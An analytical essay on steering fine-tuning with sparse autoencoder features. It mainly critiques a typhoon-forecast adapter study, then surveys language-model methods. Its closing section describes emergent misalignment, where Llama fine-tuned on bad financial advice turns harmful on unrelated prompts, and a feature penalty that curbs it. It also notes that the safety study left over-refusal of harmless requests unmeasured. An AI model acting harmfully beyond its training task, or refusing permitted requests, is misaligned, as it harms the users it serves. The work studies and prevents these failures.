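Suppose a map has 1,000 patches, 4 of which contain a cyclone. Ren and colleagues tested thresholds that filter out 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the data. If "data" means patches, these thresholds would let through 100, 10 and 1 of them. The table's counts of cyclones caught are invented but plausible for a good, imperfect feature.

The last two columns use the one-number model from earlier, where the right correction is 2 for a cyclone and 0 for an ordinary patch. The best *b* is twice the share of open patches that contain a cyclone. A cyclone that the gate misses keeps its original loss of 5.

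| Patches passed | Cyclones caught | Ordinary patches touched | Best *b* | Mean cyclone loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no gate) | 4 | 996 | 0.008 | 4.97 |
| 100 | 4 | 96 | 0.08 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.6 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4.00 |

The loosest gate opens on all four cyclones but barely improves the model on any of them, because 96% of the patches that the adapter trains on are ordinary. The strictest gate opens on only one cyclone, where the adapter corrects the model's error completely. The middle setting does best, though it misses one cyclone and raises the loss on seven ordinary patches from 1 to 1.36.

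The table also shows that the gate works partly as resampling. The middle threshold raises the share of cyclone patches in training from 0.4% to 30%, while resampling whole maps only triples it.

A better feature would improve these numbers but wouldn't solve the problem, because the right number of patches to pass changes from map to map. On a map with four cyclone patches, even with a perfect ranking, the gate would include six ordinary patches if it passed ten and miss three cyclone patches if it passed one. Its threshold would have to pass exactly four.

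A gate that uses several features opens more often, because any one of them can open it. Suppose 20 independent features are each above their thresholds on 1% of inputs. All 20 are below their thresholds on 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of inputs, so the gate opens on the other 18%. On the map above, that would be about 180 patches instead of 10. To keep the gate at 1%, each feature would have to pass its threshold on only 0.05% of inputs. If the features always passed their thresholds together, the gate would open on just 1%, and real features will fall between these cases. A rule that required at least two of the 20 independent features would open the gate on about 1.7% of inputs.

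There is a reason to accept a single feature as enough, however. The three selected features that Ren and colleagues describe in detail were active in 53%, 62% and 50% of typhoon cases. Any one of them alone would miss many storms. If they were independent, at least one would be active in 91% of cases. (These are shares of cases, so they don't show whether the feature was active near the storm or on the other side of the world.)

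A chosen feature that falls below the SAE's own cutoff can't open the gate, however low β_i is, so the cutoff acts as a second threshold. Kowsar and colleagues avoid this in their method by computing feature strengths with ReLU alone, which can keep features the SAE would normally drop. TaCT could probably do the same at the gate, since it doesn't need the SAE to reconstruct anything there. The thresholds would then have to be set again, because more features would have nonzero strengths.

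A gate therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between rare and ordinary cases. In ordinary fine-tuning, that trade-off depends mainly on how heavily the storms are weighted, while with a gate it also depends partly on the threshold. Choosing the threshold well still requires storms that were held out of training. But the gate limits the direct harm to patches that one can identify in advance, instead of exposing every input to it.

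### Using features to choose among adapters

In *Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders*, Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho train SAEs on the base model's activations and freeze them, as in TaCT, but then use the feature strengths to choose among several specialist LoRA adapters and to set the effective rank for each token. A LoRA update of rank *r* is a sum of *r* rank-one matrices, so a lower effective rank means that fewer of them act on that token. Because the features send different tokens to different adapters, they influence what each adapter learns as well as when it acts.

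They tested this method on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, across five domains. Average scores for following instructions rose by 0.016 to 0.052 over the base models, and scores for general knowledge by 0.017 to 0.023. On harder reasoning tests, scores rose only marginally, and they fell for the larger models. When the models were trained on the domains one after another, the method reduced average forgetting by 13.1%, and by 38.3% when broad instruction data came before narrower subjects.

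Ferreira and colleagues' main evidence for the SAE comes from corrupting its signal. Scores on the target domains fell by 33.6% to 65.6% when they replaced, randomised, shuffled or inverted the features, but by only 11.8% when they removed the variable rank and kept the SAE's routing. They conclude that the representation used to control the adapters matters more than the adapters' capacity.

The controls show that routing has a large effect, but they are weaker evidence that good routing requires an SAE. If the specialists were trained with the correct signal and it was corrupted only afterwards, the test sent tokens to adapters trained for something else. That would hurt any system that had learned to depend on its routing. The size of the drop also suggests that the corrupted signal probably did active harm. If the gains on the target domains were about as large as those on instruction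 following, losing a third of the score would leave the model below the base model, unless the base model scored less than about 0.1. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much the correct signal helped. A fairer test would be to retrain the same specialists with a different routing signal, such as the raw activations, and compare the two finished systems.

### Learning the gate without an SAE

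Zindari, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, dispense with the SAE and train the gates together with the adapter. Their method, DISeL, starts from a LoRA update BA*x* and puts a separate gate on each of its *r* pieces:

f(x) = B G(x) A x, with gates g_j(x) = σ(w_j · x + c_j)

G(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the *r* gates, and training sets the weights w_j and offsets c_j. Each gate is in effect a linear classifier on the raw activations, like the one suggested earlier for cases where the SAE has no suitable feature, but it trains on the fine-tuning loss instead of on failure labels. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and *r* = 8, the gates add 8,008 trainable parameters to LoRA's 16,000.

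The argument for input-dependent gates begins with a linear model. Half of the inputs need a correction M*x* and the other half need none. If both halves have the same second moments, meaning the same average products of pairs of coordinates, the best fixed update is M/2. It gives the first half only half of its correction and gives the second half an equally large correction that it doesn't need. LoRA can't do better, since it only adds a restriction on the form of the update. If the correction may depend on the input, the best choice is

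f*(x) = π(x)M*x*

where π(x) is the probability that *x* belongs to the half that needs correcting. When both halves follow normal distributions with the same covariance and different means, π(x) has exactly the form of DISeL's gate.

A hard gate applies the same correction to every patch it lets through. In the threshold table, three of the ten patches that passed the middle gate contained a cyclone, and the best single correction was 30% of the full amount for all ten. A soft gate could apply a larger correction to the patches that look most like cyclones and a smaller one to the rest.

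However, rarity makes the probabilities much less favourable than in the half-and-half model. If an activation is ten times as likely in a cyclone as elsewhere, π is 91% when cyclones make up half of the inputs, but about 4% when they make up 0.4% of patches. Zindari and colleagues illustrate the theory with two groups whose means are 12 standard deviations apart along one coordinate. Any sensible gate would separate those groups, but storms that a model forecasts badly are unlikely to stand out so clearly.

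DISeL usually trains only on the new task, without ordinary inputs that would train the gates to stay closed. Zindari and colleagues therefore start the gates nearly closed, at about 0.05 in their larger experiments, and rely on training to open them only where that lowers the loss.

After training on mathematics with DISeL, Llama 2-7B scored about 60% on school mathematics problems and only slightly below the base model on 14 unrelated tests used to measure forgetting. Mistral-7B, trained with DISeL to write code, scored above 70% on the coding test and stayed within a fraction of a percentage point of the base model on the unrelated tests. LoRA was competitive at low ranks but lost 4 to 8 points on the unrelated tests at the highest ranks. AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that prunes the update during training, forgot as little as DISeL but scored only about 40% to 50% on the new tasks.

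Zindari and colleagues measured forgetting in a smaller language model, RoBERTa, by its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting missing words. Perplexity was 6.4 before fine-tuning, about 150 after full fine-tuning, between 30 and 100 after LoRA, and about 9 after DISeL or AdaLoRA.

It is less clear that the gates prevent forgetting by closing on unrelated inputs. The table gives the gates' average values, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).

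| Model and layers | Mathematics | Code | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama trained on mathematics, middle layers | 0.407 | 0.319 | 0.179 |
| Llama trained on mathematics, late layers | 0.409 | 0.344 | 0.225 |
| Mistral trained on code, middle layers | 0.235 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| Mistral trained on code, late layers | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.307 |

On Llama, the gates are on average about twice as open for mathematics as for general text. On Mistral, they are about as open for code as for general text, yet the model forgot almost nothing. Partly closed gates make the whole update smaller, which may explain much of the benefit on Mistral. Zindari and colleagues mention that gating acts as implicit regularisation. The average gate value is a crude measure, though, because it ignores the size of the part of the update that each gate controls. It also doesn't show that more of Mistral's gates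 were fully open on code than on the other inputs.

DISeL has no exact guarantee like TaCT's. Its gates never reach zero, and most of them depend on activations that earlier adapters have changed, because DISeL adapts every linear layer in each block. Zindari and colleagues say the method doesn't guarantee that a model will keep all its earlier abilities, and that the outcome depends on the gates' starting values and learning rate.

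Learned gates can also stay almost closed when the dataset is small. This happened at the usual learning rate on the two smallest RoBERTa tasks, with 8,551 and 3,668 examples, and the adapter learned too little. Zindari and colleagues had to raise the gates' learning rate tenfold and, in some runs, start the gates further open. The same problem might arise with few separate storms to train on. TaCT's gates avoid it because they are fully open on the selected patches from the first training step.

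Ren and colleagues compared TaCT with LoRA, LoReFT and an ungated adapter, but not with an adapter whose gate was trained on the same weather data. Their comparison can therefore show whether gating helps, but not whether the gate needs an SAE.

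## Did the method improve typhoon forecasts without harming the rest?

In Ren and colleagues' tests, TaCT forecast typhoon pressure better than the base model and three other fine-tuning methods, and forecasts of other weather stayed about as accurate as before. But the improvement is small in absolute terms, and an ordinary adapter achieved most of it. The results also don't establish that the counterfactual test picks better features than a simple comparison of activations.

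### The test

The SAE reads layer 18 of Baguan and has 15,360 features. Training it took 12 hours on six A800 graphics processors, a step that LoRA doesn't need. Ren and colleagues selected features using 438 typhoon samples from 2021, trained the adapter on ERA5 maps from 1979 to 2021, and tested it on storms from 2022 in the western Pacific, the eastern Pacific and the North Atlantic. They call all of these storms typhoons, though the term properly applies only to those in the western Pacific. For each storm, they scored forecasts of the lowest sea-level pressure and the highest wind speed 10 metres above the surface.

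Training stopped after 6,000 steps for every method to save computing. The archive contains about 63,000 six-hourly maps, so training could have covered them all only if each step used at least 11 maps.

Testing on a later year keeps the test storms out of the training data, but Ren and colleagues mention no separate validation year for choosing settings such as the threshold and the number of features. If they chose these using the 2022 storms, the reported errors are somewhat too low. The paper is a preprint from March 2026 that still has placeholder conference details. It links to code in an anonymous repository, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

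The 438 samples amount to 30% of a year's maps, but the true share of maps with a cyclone is probably much higher, because Ren and colleagues drew the samples at random from maps with active cyclones. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found usable cyclone records for 72% of the six-hourly steps in 2018 and 2019 (2,115 of 2,920). MacMillan and Ouellette found a cyclone somewhere in the world at every step they sampled from 2019 to 2021, but it covered only about one in 10,000 positions on GraphCast's mesh, or about four of 40,962.

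Typhoons are therefore rare more in space than in time. Most maps contain one, but nearly all of every map is other weather, so choosing maps with typhoons does little to focus the search for features.

### Errors in typhoon forecasts

Ren and colleagues report that TaCT cut the error in 72-hour forecasts by 9.3% for pressure and 4.8% for wind, but they don't say whether these figures cover one basin or all three. They give more detail for another set of forecasts, and the table shows the mean absolute error in minimum pressure for that set.

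| Method | North Atlantic | Western Pacific | Eastern Pacific | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 132.09 | 82.09 | 67.73 | 93.97 |
| LoReFT | 131.99 | 82.01 | 67.67 | 93.89 |
| LoRA | 124.18 | 78.39 | 65.13 | 89.23 |
| Ungated adapter | 123.28 | 78.35 | 64.58 | 88.74 |
| TaCT | 119.21 | 76.88 | 63.53 | 86.54 |

TaCT has the lowest error in every basin. Its average error is 7.9% below the base model's and 2.5% below the ungated adapter's. The ungated adapter alone gained 5.2 points, about 70% of TaCT's 7.4. LoReFT's result is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, since LoReFT adjusts only the first 128 positions on the map.

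Ren and colleagues give no unit or lead time for these figures. The unit must be pascals, which they use when they plot typhoon pressure, because an average error of 94 hPa would be as large as the whole pressure drop in a very strong typhoon. The lead time is probably six hours, because the same TaCT figures reappear in a test of different random seeds, which they present with plots of six-hour forecasts. If both are right, Baguan's average error at six hours was 0.94 hPa, and TaCT reduced it by 0.07 hPa.

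An error this small also confirms that Ren and colleagues measured it against ERA5 rather than observations of the storms, since ERA5's minimum pressures can be more than 40 hPa too high. Niu and colleagues report that ERA5's peak winds were off by 11.53 metres per second in the North Atlantic, even more than in the western Pacific. TaCT therefore brought Baguan closer to ERA5's weakened version of each storm. The forecasts may also have moved closer to the real storms if Baguan's storms were even weaker than ERA5's before TaCT, but Ren and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not their direction.

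Three of TaCT's developers also worked on BaguanCyclone, described by Niu and colleagues, which addresses the same weakness differently. It uses separate networks, trained on records of observed storms, to predict the storm's centre and peak wind from Baguan's forecast. Measured against such records, mostly from 2024, BaguanCyclone's wind errors were 34% lower on average than those of AI models without the correction. This can't be compared directly with TaCT's 4.8%, because the years and the reference data differ. BaguanCyclone leaves the global forecast unchanged, so it can't harm other variables, but it also doesn't strengthen the storm in that forecast.

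One concern about gating is that the correction could compound over the 12 passes and produce a runaway storm. TaCT's percentage gain in pressure was at least as large at 72 hours as it seems to have been at six, so this didn't happen in most storms, though an average could hide a few cases.

### The rest of the forecast

Ren and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning harmed global forecasts by comparing 72-hour forecasts from before and after it. TaCT reduced the error in z850 (the geopotential at 850 hPa, which measures the height of that pressure surface) by 2, while LoRA increased it by 4. The error in temperature at the same level didn't change with TaCT and rose by 0.1 with LoRA. They report that TaCT stayed closer to the base model than the other methods on every variable they evaluated.

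These changes are small. In m²/s², the usual unit for geopotential, a change of 4 is about 0.4 metres in height. Ren and colleagues don't report how much the changes vary between training runs, so the fall of 2 may not differ reliably from zero.

If the fall in z850 error is real, most of it must have come from weather other than typhoons, either because the gate opened there or because changes spread there during the 12 steps. Cyclones covered only about one in 10,000 positions on GraphCast's mesh. Even if they took up 0.5% of grid points, the figure that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, the error at those points would have to fall by an average of 400 to lower the global mean absolute error by 2 on their own. That is about 40 metres in height, or roughly 5 hPa of pressure. TaCT reduced the error in typhoon pressure by about 9%, so a 5 hPa reduction would require an original error of more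 than 50 hPa, which is implausibly large.

The improvement on ordinary weather is good for forecasts, but it makes the gain on typhoons harder to explain. Part of that gain may come from the same general improvement rather than from a typhoon-specific one. Comparing errors at patches where the gate opened with errors at patches where it stayed closed would help separate the two effects.

### Which parts of the method matter

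Ren and colleagues tested three ablations of TaCT, which are versions with one part removed or replaced to see how much that part contributes. The first uses randomly chosen features. The second ranks features by the difference in their activation between patches that contain a storm's centre and all other patches. The third appears to have no gate, although its description is inconsistent.

| Version | Western Pacific | Eastern Pacific | North Atlantic | Mean |
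|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 82.30 | 67.97 | 131.48 | 93.92 |
| Apparently no gate | 80.21 | 67.34 | 126.50 | 91.35 |
| Activation difference | 78.09 | 64.80 | 121.36 | 88.08 |
| TaCT | 76.88 | 63.53 | 119.21 | 86.54 |

With random features, the average error is almost the same as the base model's 93.97, so the choice of features matters a great deal. But random features may fail simply because many SAE features are dead or rarely active near storms, and a gate that stays closed around a typhoon can't improve its forecast. Ren and colleagues don't report how often the random gate opened. It would be useful to compare TaCT with a gate that uses no features and opens on every patch within some distance of a deep low.

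Ranking by activation difference recovers most of the benefit. The counterfactual test lowers the average error by only another 1.5 Pa, or 1.75%, which is no more than the variation between training runs. Ren and colleagues trained TaCT with three random seeds and give the results by basin:

| Seed | Western Pacific | Eastern Pacific | North Atlantic | Mean (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 76.88 | 63.53 | 119.21 | 86.54 |
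| 2025 | 77.92 | 64.06 | 121.55 | 87.84 |
| 2026 | 75.84 | 61.97 | 116.56 | 84.79 |

The main results use the first seed, whose average is the middle of the three, so Ren and colleagues didn't pick the best run. The three averages have a mean of 86.39 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. All three are below the 88.08 for activation difference, but the worst is only 0.24 below, and that run did slightly worse than activation difference in the North Atlantic.

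There is only one result for each alternative. Suppose the alternatives vary between seeds as much as TaCT does. The difference between one run of an alternative and the mean of three TaCT runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.8, even if the two methods are equally good. Here are the differences that the published figures give:

| Compared with TaCT's three-seed mean | Difference in error |
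|---|---|
| Activation difference | 1.7 |
| Ungated adapter | 2.4 |
| Apparently no gate | 5.0 |
| Random features | 7.5 |

The gap for random features is about four times what chance would typically produce, while the gap for activation difference is about what chance would produce. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and the true variation of a difference could be smaller if methods with the same seed tend to do well or badly together. So the counterfactual test may still add something. Running activation difference with the other two seeds would be an easy way to find out.

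### Two results for an ungated adapter

How much the gate contributes depends on which ungated adapter it is compared with. In the ablation's caption, Ren and colleagues describe the version that scored 91.35 as TaCT without counterfactual selection, but in the text they describe it as TaCT without the gate, which is an ordinary adapter. The text is probably right, since the random and activation-difference versions already test the selection. If so, they report two different results for an ordinary adapter, 91.35 in the ablation and 88.74 in the comparison of fine-tuning methods.

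Training data could explain the difference. Ren and colleagues say that they trained on unlabelled ERA5 maps from the whole archive, but that the comparison with an average of 88.74 used "the same typhoon dataset" for every method. If the two adapters differ only in their data, training on typhoon data improved the ungated adapter's typhoon forecasts and cut the gate's advantage from 4.8 Pa to 2.2 Pa. That would make sense if the gate works partly by resampling, since an ungated adapter could get some of the same benefit from better-chosen maps.

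It isn't clear that this comparison was fair to either side. TaCT's figures here are identical to those in the ablation, so they almost certainly come from the same trained model. Either TaCT trained on typhoon data in both cases, or it trained on the archive and the competing methods trained on something else.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the other methods may have overfitted the scarce typhoon data. They would need to show that those methods did much better on their training storms than on new ones, but they don't report errors on the training storms. LoRA and the ungated adapter both beat the base model by more than 5% on storms from a later year, so any overfitting was mild. LoRA's drawback in these results is that it made forecasts of other weather slightly less accurate.

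Ren and colleagues also varied the threshold and the number of features, but they discuss only the number of features. Adding features lowered the error up to a point, then raised it. They attribute the rise to noise from the extra features. Another possibility is that each added feature opens the gate on more ordinary patches, which would make typhoons a smaller share of what the adapter trains on.

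### What the named features show

Ren and colleagues describe six features in detail, three of which TaCT selected. For each feature, they report the share of typhoon cases in which it was active and how much fine-tuning reduced the error in those cases.

| Label | Selected | Cases where active | Error reduction in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical Cyclone Barotropic Core | Yes | 50.44% | 11.4% |
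| Transient Waves | Yes | 52.85% | 9.3% |
| Polar Vortex Edge Filamentation | Yes | 62.28% | 6.5% |
| Ocean–Land Teleconnection Pattern | No | 56.36% | 8.8% |
| Solar Radiation | No | 40.13% | 7.0% |
| Double-jet Waveguide Pattern | No | 0.22% | 0.003% |

They take this as evidence that the search finds features related to typhoons. The last feature was active in only one case, so the comparison with it is not informative. The other two unselected features were active about as often as the selected ones, and the errors in those cases fell by similar amounts. Errors fell more for both of these features than for the polar vortex feature, which TaCT did select.

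Ren and colleagues say that these two features are also relevant to typhoons and contribute to the improvement. The features can't have contributed through the gate, which responds only to selected features. TaCT reduced pressure errors by about 8% to 9% over all typhoon cases, so we would expect a similar reduction for any feature active in a random half of them. Most of the reductions in the last column may therefore reflect only the average improvement.

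The cyclone core feature is the exception. If errors fell by 7.9% on average, and the original errors were about the same with and without the feature, then errors fell by 11.4% in cases where it was active and by only about 4% in the others. We would expect this if the feature helped open the gate where the model needed correcting. The same calculation for the polar vortex feature gives reductions of 6.5% where it was active and about 10% elsewhere. Using the 72-hour average of 9.3% changes these estimates, but not which group of cases improved more for either feature.

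The labels are also hard to reconcile. If Ren and colleagues counted a feature as active when it was active anywhere on the map, a solar radiation feature should be active in nearly every case, not 40% of them, because the sun is always shining somewhere. If they counted only activity near the storm, 40% would be plausible for daylight, but a feature for the edge of the polar vortex shouldn't be active near 62% of tropical storms. One of the two labels is probably wrong or too broad. It could be the solar one, since MacMillan and Ouellette found features in GraphCast that follow the daily cycle only over certain surfaces, such as deserts or oceans. A feature like that could be inactive everywhere on some maps.

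Ren and colleagues looked at where the transient waves feature was active on maps of wind and geopotential at 500 hPa. The active areas formed a chain around the middle latitudes, with nine or ten waves in a full circle, and moved with the troughs. This supports the label better than the language model's answer alone. They argue that such waves disturb the winds that steer cyclones and so affect how storms develop. That is reasonable meteorology, but they measured only pressure and wind, not storm tracks, and didn't adjust the feature's activity to see whether storms changed. The feature's activity could also reflect the season or the general state of the atmosphere.

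The percentages in the table also imply the sample size. If one case is 0.22% of the total, there were about 450 cases, and all six percentages fit exactly if there were 456. These are presumably the test cases from 2022. Liu and colleagues used 4,118 six-hourly records from 205 cyclones, about 20 per cyclone. At that rate, 456 cases would come from about 23 storms, or more if Ren and colleagues sampled each storm less often. A few unusual storms could noticeably change the average for such a small group, and training with more seeds would not reduce that uncertainty.

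### Would another SAE give the same result?

TaCT's results come from one SAE at one layer of one model. Ren and colleagues don't report retraining the SAE for their three seeds, so the seeds may have changed only the adapter's training. Liu and colleagues compared five SAEs, each with 4,096 features, trained on the same GraphCast layer from different random starts. They measured how well each feature's active area matched a cyclone's area.

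In the main SAE, the best feature had a median F1 score of 0.512, and the next best had 0.203. Across the five SAEs, the best feature's score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. The numbering and ranking of the features differed between SAEs. In one SAE, the feature that best matched the storm's position was not the one that best matched the pattern of low pressure around it. A gate built on a few features could therefore work well with one SAE and less well with another.

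Liu and colleagues also estimated how many features share the information about a cyclone. They gave each feature a share *p* of the total match and calculated 1/Σp², which equals 10 if ten features have equal shares and 1 if one feature accounts for the whole match. The result was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The intensity measure is lenient, because a feature gets some credit whenever its peak strength is closer to the storm's intensity than zero would be. Even so, TaCT is meant to correct intensity, and these figures give little reason to expect a few features to contain it.

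This is a bigger problem for the search, which favours changing only a few features, than for the gate. The gate only has to detect where to act, and the adapter can then use the whole activation to determine the storm's intensity. That may be one reason simply choosing features that are active on typhoon patches worked nearly as well.

A feature that marks mature storms well can still miss them early on. Liu and colleagues followed their best feature through Hurricane Dorian in 2019. At first the feature was weak and covered only part of the cyclone. On 1 September, near the storm's peak, its F1 score reached 0.846. The feature then faded while the storm continued. A gate with a high threshold on this feature would mostly stay closed while the storm was developing, which is when a forecast of its later strength needs the correction. TaCT's other features might cover that stage, but Ren and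 colleagues don't report errors by stage of development.

The choice of layer could also matter. In the first seven of GraphCast's 16 layers, the leading cyclone feature matched the storm's current position at least as well as its position six hours later. From the eighth layer onward, it matched the later position better. If Baguan works similarly, an early adapter would act at the storm's current position and a late one at its predicted position. Ren and colleagues placed theirs after layer 18 and didn't report trying another layer.

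## In what other ways can SAE features direct training?

TaCT uses SAE features to select the inputs an update acts on. Features can also set the directions in which an update writes, mark information that training isn't allowed to use, define a penalty, or help choose the training examples. Researchers have tried all of these on language models, more often to control what a model learns during fine-tuning than to repair errors it already makes.

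These methods need the SAE only during training, so the finished model runs without it. However, the model also has no gate, so its ordinary outputs are not guaranteed to stay the same.

### The direction of the update

A LoRA adapter adds BA*x* to a layer's output, and BA*x* is always a combination of the columns of B. Standard LoRA starts those columns at zero and lets training find them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, start them from SAE features instead. Their aim is to teach language models to refuse harmful requests. At each chosen layer, they do the following:

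1. Run the base model and an SAE on safe and unsafe responses, and keep the 30% of features whose mean strength differs most between the two.
2. Collect the decoder directions of these features and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions that a set of vectors mostly share.
3. Set the columns of B to 0.1 times the first 16 of these directions, then train the adapter as usual.

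If we selected only feature 1 from the SAE we worked through by hand, B would start as 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0). At first, the adapter could move activations only along that direction, but it would do so on every input, even when feature 1 is inactive. Because B would no longer start at zero, the model's output would change slightly before any training, unless A started at zero instead.

The training data were about 11,500 conversations in which an assistant resisted attempts to get harmful answers, plus a smaller set of general instructions. Another language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as safe. The table gives the share of safe responses, followed by average accuracy on five benchmarks of general ability.

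| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.8%, 0.431 | 57.6%, 0.411 | 62.0%, 0.674 |
| Safety prompt, no training | 88.0%, 0.392 | 94.2%, 0.390 | 90.6%, 0.545 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2%, 0.321 | 92.2%, 0.313 | 92.8%, 0.339 |
| LoRA | 87.6%, 0.362 | 92.4%, 0.350 | 92.0%, 0.652 |
| LoRA started from SAE directions | 96.8%, 0.366 | 99.6%, 0.404 | 99.2%, 0.670 |

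The SAE version updates only 0.19–0.24% of the parameters, about the same as LoRA, and is the safest method in the table on all three models. It also loses less general ability than LoRA or full fine-tuning. (For Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues give its ability as 0.366 in the main results and 0.400 elsewhere, so the size of the loss on that model is uncertain.)

The fine-tuning baselines were weak, though. On Gemma-2-9B, a paragraph of safety instructions in the prompt did better than either LoRA or full fine-tuning. A model that refused every request would score 100% for safety, and none of the tests measured how often the models refused harmless requests, which is the most likely way for common-case performance to suffer.

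It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the SAE. Wang and colleagues didn't try two obvious controls: starting B from 16 random perpendicular directions, or from the main directions of the raw activations. Their results also vary oddly with the choice of layers. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reached 92.8% with layer 10 alone and 96.2% with layer 20 alone, but only 86.6% with both. Results may therefore vary by several points from one training run to the next. The gain of 7 to 9 points over LoRA on three models is probably too consistent to be noise, but the small differences between variants could be noise.

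The 16 directions are also only loosely related to safety. Keeping 30% of an SAE's roughly 16,000 features leaves about 4,900, more than twice the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's activations. Principal component analysis then picks the directions these features share, whether or not those directions separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues report that about 35% of the identified features have safety-related labels, compared with under 5% of random features. Both figures can't be right for the full selection, because 35% of 4,900 is more than 10% of the whole SAE, so more than 10% of random features would have such labels too. The 35% presumably describes a smaller group at the top of the ranking.

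### What the recovery theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically for using an SAE. Suppose safe and unsafe responses differ in *r* concepts, each with its own direction in the activations. Subtracting the mean activation on unsafe responses from the mean on safe ones gives a single vector, which captures one dimension and misses the other *r* − 1, however large the sample. By their measure, the error is √(r − 1), or 3.87 for 16 concepts.

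With SAE features, the error is at most

2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν)

where ν is the largest distance between a decoder direction and the true direction of its concept. The constant σ₀ is small when the true directions are close to redundant. As ν approaches zero, so does the error.

The theorem assumes that every concept has its own SAE feature, with little cross-talk, and that every concept unrelated to safety has exactly the same mean strength in both groups. Splitting and absorption violate the first assumption. With *r* = 16 and σ₀ = 0.5, the bound falls below 3.87 only if ν is less than about 0.08, which for directions of length 1 means an angle of under 5 degrees. Nobody can check this in a real language model because the true directions are unknown.

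The comparison is also unfair, because one vector cannot span 16 dimensions. A fairer baseline would use 16 directions from the raw activations, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The subspace spanned by B also rotated during training, ending an average of 41 to 54 degrees from where it started. (At 45 degrees, half of a vector's squared length lies outside the original subspace.) An extra loss term limited the rotation to between 10 and 13 degrees, but lowered safety on Gemma-2-2B by 1.6 percentage points. The smaller rotation makes the finished adapter easier to describe in terms of the original features. However, the term is imprecise because it penalises everything in the activation outside the chosen directions, whereas Kowsar and colleagues' penalty applies only to the update.

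### What training may not use

Fine-tuning data often fit more than one rule, so a model can learn the wrong one. The classifier in Muhamed and colleagues' test learned to rely on gender instead of profession, and they removed the gender information after training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) remove unwanted features during training, so that the model can't learn to rely on them (*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*).

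To remove a feature with direction **d**, of length 1, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · **d**)**d**

In the earlier example, h = (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) and feature 1 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product is 2.0, so removing the feature leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0.1). The later layers receive this activation, and training uses the same data and loss as usual.

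The effect on learning follows from the chain rule. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to *h* is

g − (g · **d**)**d**

which has no part along **d**. Changing the feature's strength at this layer can't lower the training loss, so the gradient never asks for it. If the only way to improve were to strengthen the feature, *g* would point along **d** and the whole gradient would vanish. If there is another way to improve, that part of the gradient survives, and training has to use it.

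This protection is limited because it removes only one direction, and other directions may contain the same information, especially if the SAE has split a concept over several features. Earlier layers can also change the feature as a side effect of learning something else.

Restoring the feature after training can also cause errors. The model in the counterfactual test outputs 3z₁ + z₂, so if both features have a strength of 1 and the correct answer is 4, the base model is right. Removing feature 1 lowers the output to 1, and an adapter trained in that state learns to add 3. When the feature is restored, the output is 7. The method is therefore safe only for features that the correct answer doesn't depend on, such as gender in the profession test. Removing a cyclone feature while training on typhoons would teach the adapter to compensate for its absence, and the finished model would probably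 overshoot.

### What training is penalised for

A penalty leaves the feature in place but increases the training loss when fine-tuning changes it. The best-developed example addresses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice and try to keep it from behaving harmfully on other tasks. This is a hard test because the behaviour they want to keep closely resembles the one they want to prevent.

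They start by letting the failure happen. They train one model without any protection, then compare it with the base model on 44 general prompts, using an SAE at layer 20:

1. Find the features whose mean strength rose or fell most between the two models.
2. Steer the base model in the direction of each change, and steer the misaligned model in the opposite direction. Keep features that bring on misalignment in the first case and reduce it in the second.
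3. Try several steering strengths for each remaining feature, and rank the features by the largest effect they have while incoherent responses stay within a limit, such as 10%. Keep the top 20.

Unlike TaCT's scores, BLOCK-EM keeps the direction of each change. Let K⁺ be the selected features that rose and K⁻ those that fell. For each token, the penalty is

L_block = Σ_{i∈K⁺} max(0, z_i − z_i^base)² + Σ_{i∈K⁻} max(0, z_i^base − z_i)²

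where z_i is the feature's strength in the model being trained and z_i^base is its strength in a frozen copy of the base model on the same text. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the average of this penalty. If a feature in K⁺ has a strength of 1 in the base model and 3 in the new one, it adds 4 to the penalty. If its strength falls to 0.5, it adds nothing, so training is free to weaken it.

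Without the penalty, 40% of responses to a separate set of general prompts were misaligned, compared with none from the base model. A λ of 1,000 cut this to 21%, with almost no incoherent text. A λ of 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of responses were then incoherent. Much of this incoherence seems to have come from the layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't constrain. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its original level.

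The same 20 features also worked for other narrow tasks, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. On average across six tasks, setting λ to 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93%, raised incoherent responses by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered performance on the narrow task by a relative 4.1%. So the features found in one search can be reused in several training runs, at least when the runs cause the same kind of failure.

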